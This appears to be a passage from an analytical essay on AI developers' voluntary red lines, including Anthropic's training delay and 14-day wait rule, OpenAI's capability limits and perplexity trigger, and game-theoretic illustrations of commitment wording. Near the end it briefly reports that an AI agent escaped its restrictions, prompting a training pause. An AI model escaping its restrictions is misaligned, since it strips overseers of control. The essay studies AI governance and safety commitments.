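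Anthropic's delay of training had no trigger, so it is a decision rather than a red line. A post on techtrenches.dev objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts. The post adds that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October, as a risk to investors. The disclosure suggests that the delay is real, since false statements in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, but also that the later announcement revealed less than it seemed to.

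Under the second measure, a standing rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors. Amodei called it an experiment and said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

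To illustrate how much difference the wait makes with invented figures, suppose a developer finishes a new model every 120 days, and research goes twice as fast with the new model as with the old one. If the developer makes one unit of progress a day with the old model, it makes 240 units in a cycle when it uses the new one immediately.

| Wait before using the new model | Progress in 120 days | Reduction |
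|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | None |
| 14 days | 226 | 6% |
| 60 days | 180 | 25% |
| 90 days | 150 | 38% |

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. On these figures, Anthropic's voluntary rule would slow research only slightly, though it would give staff two weeks to look for problems first. The rule also exempts safety research and leaves Anthropic to judge what counts, although many projects make models both safer and more capable.

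Evaluators working inside Anthropic could check both measures. In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access similar to employees', and they have since begun work. Mowshowitz says the access has fallen short of what Amodei promised, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets. Without enough access, an evaluator can't tell whether a new model is helping with forbidden research.

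OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

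They do propose a way of measuring progress. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If a model gives the correct words in a passage the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4. The model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time.

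This numerical trigger would be more precise than "superintelligence". But the score depends on the text and on how the model divides it into pieces, and OpenAI calculates its scores with internal code. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between developers and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make its systems far more capable without reaching the threshold. This is the "green light" problem that Michaels described, and developers who knew the threshold would have a reason to focus on improvements the score doesn't measure.

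### One line in three wordings

The wording of a promise affects rivals as well as the company that makes it. Suppose a developer called Larch is considering a red line on automated research, and its main rival is called Rowan.

| Wording | Does it bind Larch? | Can Rowan exploit it? | What would abandoning it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and unconditional: "We will not train a model that can replace our research staff until outside reviewers agree that we can control it" | Yes, if the damage from breaking it exceeds the loss from falling behind | Yes, by racing while Larch waits | The most, because everyone can see the reversal |
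| Public and conditional on rivals: the same, "as long as other leading developers do so too" | Only while the others hold back, or while Larch admits that they do | Less, because Larch may race if Rowan does | Less, because Larch can blame Rowan |
| Private and conditional: Larch's chief executive says the same to Rowan's | Weakly | Yes, if Rowan can race without Larch noticing | Mainly Rowan's trust, unless the promise leaks |

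More invented figures illustrate these differences. Each company gains 60 points if both hold back and 40 if both race. If only one races, it gains 80 and the other gains 10. A company that breaks a public promise loses 25 points in staff, customers and goodwill.

After Larch's unconditional promise, Rowan would gain 80 points by racing and 60 by holding back, so it races. Larch would then get 10 points by keeping its promise and 15 by breaking it (a gain of 40 minus 25 for the damage from breaking the promise). It therefore breaks the promise and ends up worse off than if it had made none. If the damage were 35 points, Larch would keep its promise and Rowan would keep the whole advantage. This is roughly the situation Anthropic said it feared when it withdrew its pledge.

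The unconditional promise works much better if it changes what people expect of Rowan. Suppose Larch's example means that Rowan would lose recruits worth 25 points by racing alone. Racing is then worth 55 to Rowan, less than the 60 it gets by holding back, so it holds back too. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". His argument and Kaplan's can both be right, but for different promises. A firm can easily copy a rival's testing methods, while the loss from a long pause may exceed the value of any recruits.

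With the conditional wording, Rowan loses its advantage if Larch notices that it is racing. If Larch notices in time to race as well, both get 40. Rowan therefore holds back if

80 − 40d < 60,

where d is the chance that Larch notices. That chance has to be more than 50 per cent. Larch might also cheat, but it would lose another 25 points if exposed, so a 31 per cent chance of exposure is enough to deter it. After a private promise there is no public penalty, and the chance has to be above 50 per cent for Larch too.

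Developers may have trouble reaching either figure. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. Conditional promises also weaken as the number of rivals grows. If Larch promises to hold back only when five rivals all do, and each independently does so 80 per cent of the time, Larch is bound about 33 per cent of the time. techtrenches.dev made this objection to an earlier Anthropic pledge, calling it one "that never has to be kept" because some rival would always refuse.

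Larch can also use doubt about rivals as an excuse. If it says that Rowan has secretly started training, the public can't easily tell whether this is true, and may not blame Larch for doing the same. A condition on rivals is therefore safer when someone other than Larch decides whether the rivals have broken it.

The private wording lets Larch describe its security problems in detail and lets Rowan slow down without seeming to obey a competitor. But staff can't enforce a promise they don't know about, and competition law may forbid two companies from secretly agreeing to delay their products. Telling a regulator instead would avoid part of this problem, and the regulator could judge whether the promise was kept.

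### The case for if-then commitments

Anthropic's first policy and OpenAI's framework are examples of if-then commitments, a term Karnofsky explained in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. In one of his examples, the ability is guiding a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction.

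People who disagree about how likely AI is to develop a dangerous ability can still agree on a commitment to adopt safeguards if it does. Suppose the safeguards would impose a burden of 20 points and prevent 200 points of harm if the ability appeared. An optimist thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it will, and a pessimist 60 per cent. The optimist would reject the safeguards now, since they would prevent only 10 points of harm on average. But both would accept them if the ability appeared, because the harm prevented would then be ten times the burden. This assumes that tests would detect the ability in time and that developers could still build the safeguards then, so they need to start some of the work earlier.

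A promise with a named trigger can push a developer to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic counts this among the successes of its earlier policy. In May 2025, it introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. Other developers copied the general approach. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risks below them.

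The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations in September 2025, when it had more than 200 prominent signatories. It suggests examples, such as bans on AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves without permission, but leaves the final list to governments.

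Binding rules would remove much of the disadvantage a developer faces when it holds back alone, so Anthropic's reason for weakening its own promise is also an argument for the Call. Anthropic also says that third parties should probably decide whether a developer's case for safety is good enough. In his November essay, Amodei asked for laws that would let regulators block training as well as release. Altman and Brockman rely mainly on standards that developers agree on among themselves. A month before the Call's deadline, Business Standard noted that existing laws in California, New York and the European Union neither created a global authority nor limited how fast models could improve themselves.

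An agreement would still have to define what triggers it. Governments can describe fairly clearly what a ban on giving AI control of nuclear weapons would prohibit. A ban on models that are too capable has the same measurement problems as threats to sabotage AI projects. A government that signed such a ban might also doubt that others were complying.

### When the line moves

The main objection to voluntary red lines is that a company can move them as its models get close to them. Anthropic's scaling policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last six months of that period. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had finished some evaluations three days late, and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its stronger security standard, it expanded the list of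 insiders the standard did not have to protect against. In May 2026, it revised a threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

Some of these changes may have been improvements, since a policy fixed in 2023 would probably have been a poor guide to the models of 2026. Anthropic said the longer interval would prevent rushed tests and the revised weapons threshold would better match the danger it had in mind. Not every revision loosened the policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body intended to protect its public mission, the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

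Corrections can be told from retreats less by counting revisions than by asking whether each one relaxes the trigger, the required safeguards or the promise to stop, and whether the company made it before or after it had reason to think a model was close to the trigger. The insider change and the withdrawal of the pause look worse by these criteria than the longer interval. A developer could answer the suspicion of retreat by letting an outside body approve any weakening, or by delaying its effect for several months, so that it could not relax a rule for a model it was about to release.

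Developers' pauses in 2026 are also a reason not to rely on announced lines alone. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its restrictions, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Anthropic's delay followed no public trigger, and the company had said in April that it remained free to pause even when its policy did not require it. This freedom lets a company respond to dangers it didn't foresee, but also lets it continue when its earlier promise would have required it to stop.

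### What carries over from states

The findings about wording apply best to AI developers because they depend on what others can observe, not on whether the speaker has an army. A vague trigger invites disputes, a precise one leaves similar conduct uncovered, and a condition that only the speaker can judge gives the speaker an excuse not to act. Patell and Guest's doubts about sunk costs as proof of restraint also apply to safety spending. Such spending shows that a company values safety or its reputation, but not that it will stop when stopping becomes expensive.

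The theory of audience costs applies to AI developers only in broad outline. The survey figures measure how Americans judge presidents after empty threats, so they are not a sound basis for predicting how engineers or shareholders will react to a revised safety policy. Levy and colleagues' finding that voters punish a broken assurance less than an abandoned threat is suggestive, but it also concerned war. Better evidence about companies would come from resignations, recruitment and lost contracts after they broke particular promises.

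Sagan's commitment trap is mostly an analogy when applied to AI developers. A president caught in it may start a nuclear war to keep his word, while a developer would delay a product, which is usually the purpose of its promise. The nearest equivalent for developers arises if a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead. Whether this would make the world less safe depends on how close behind the careless company is and whether the pause persuades anyone else to slow down.

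The evidence on provocation hardly applies to a promise of self-restraint, because rivals have no threat to resent. It is more relevant to the Pentagon's public ultimatum, which made it harder for Anthropic to give way without embarrassment, as public threats do in Kurizaki's model. One refusal is too little evidence to tell whether a private demand would have worked better, and Anthropic may have meant to refuse anyway.
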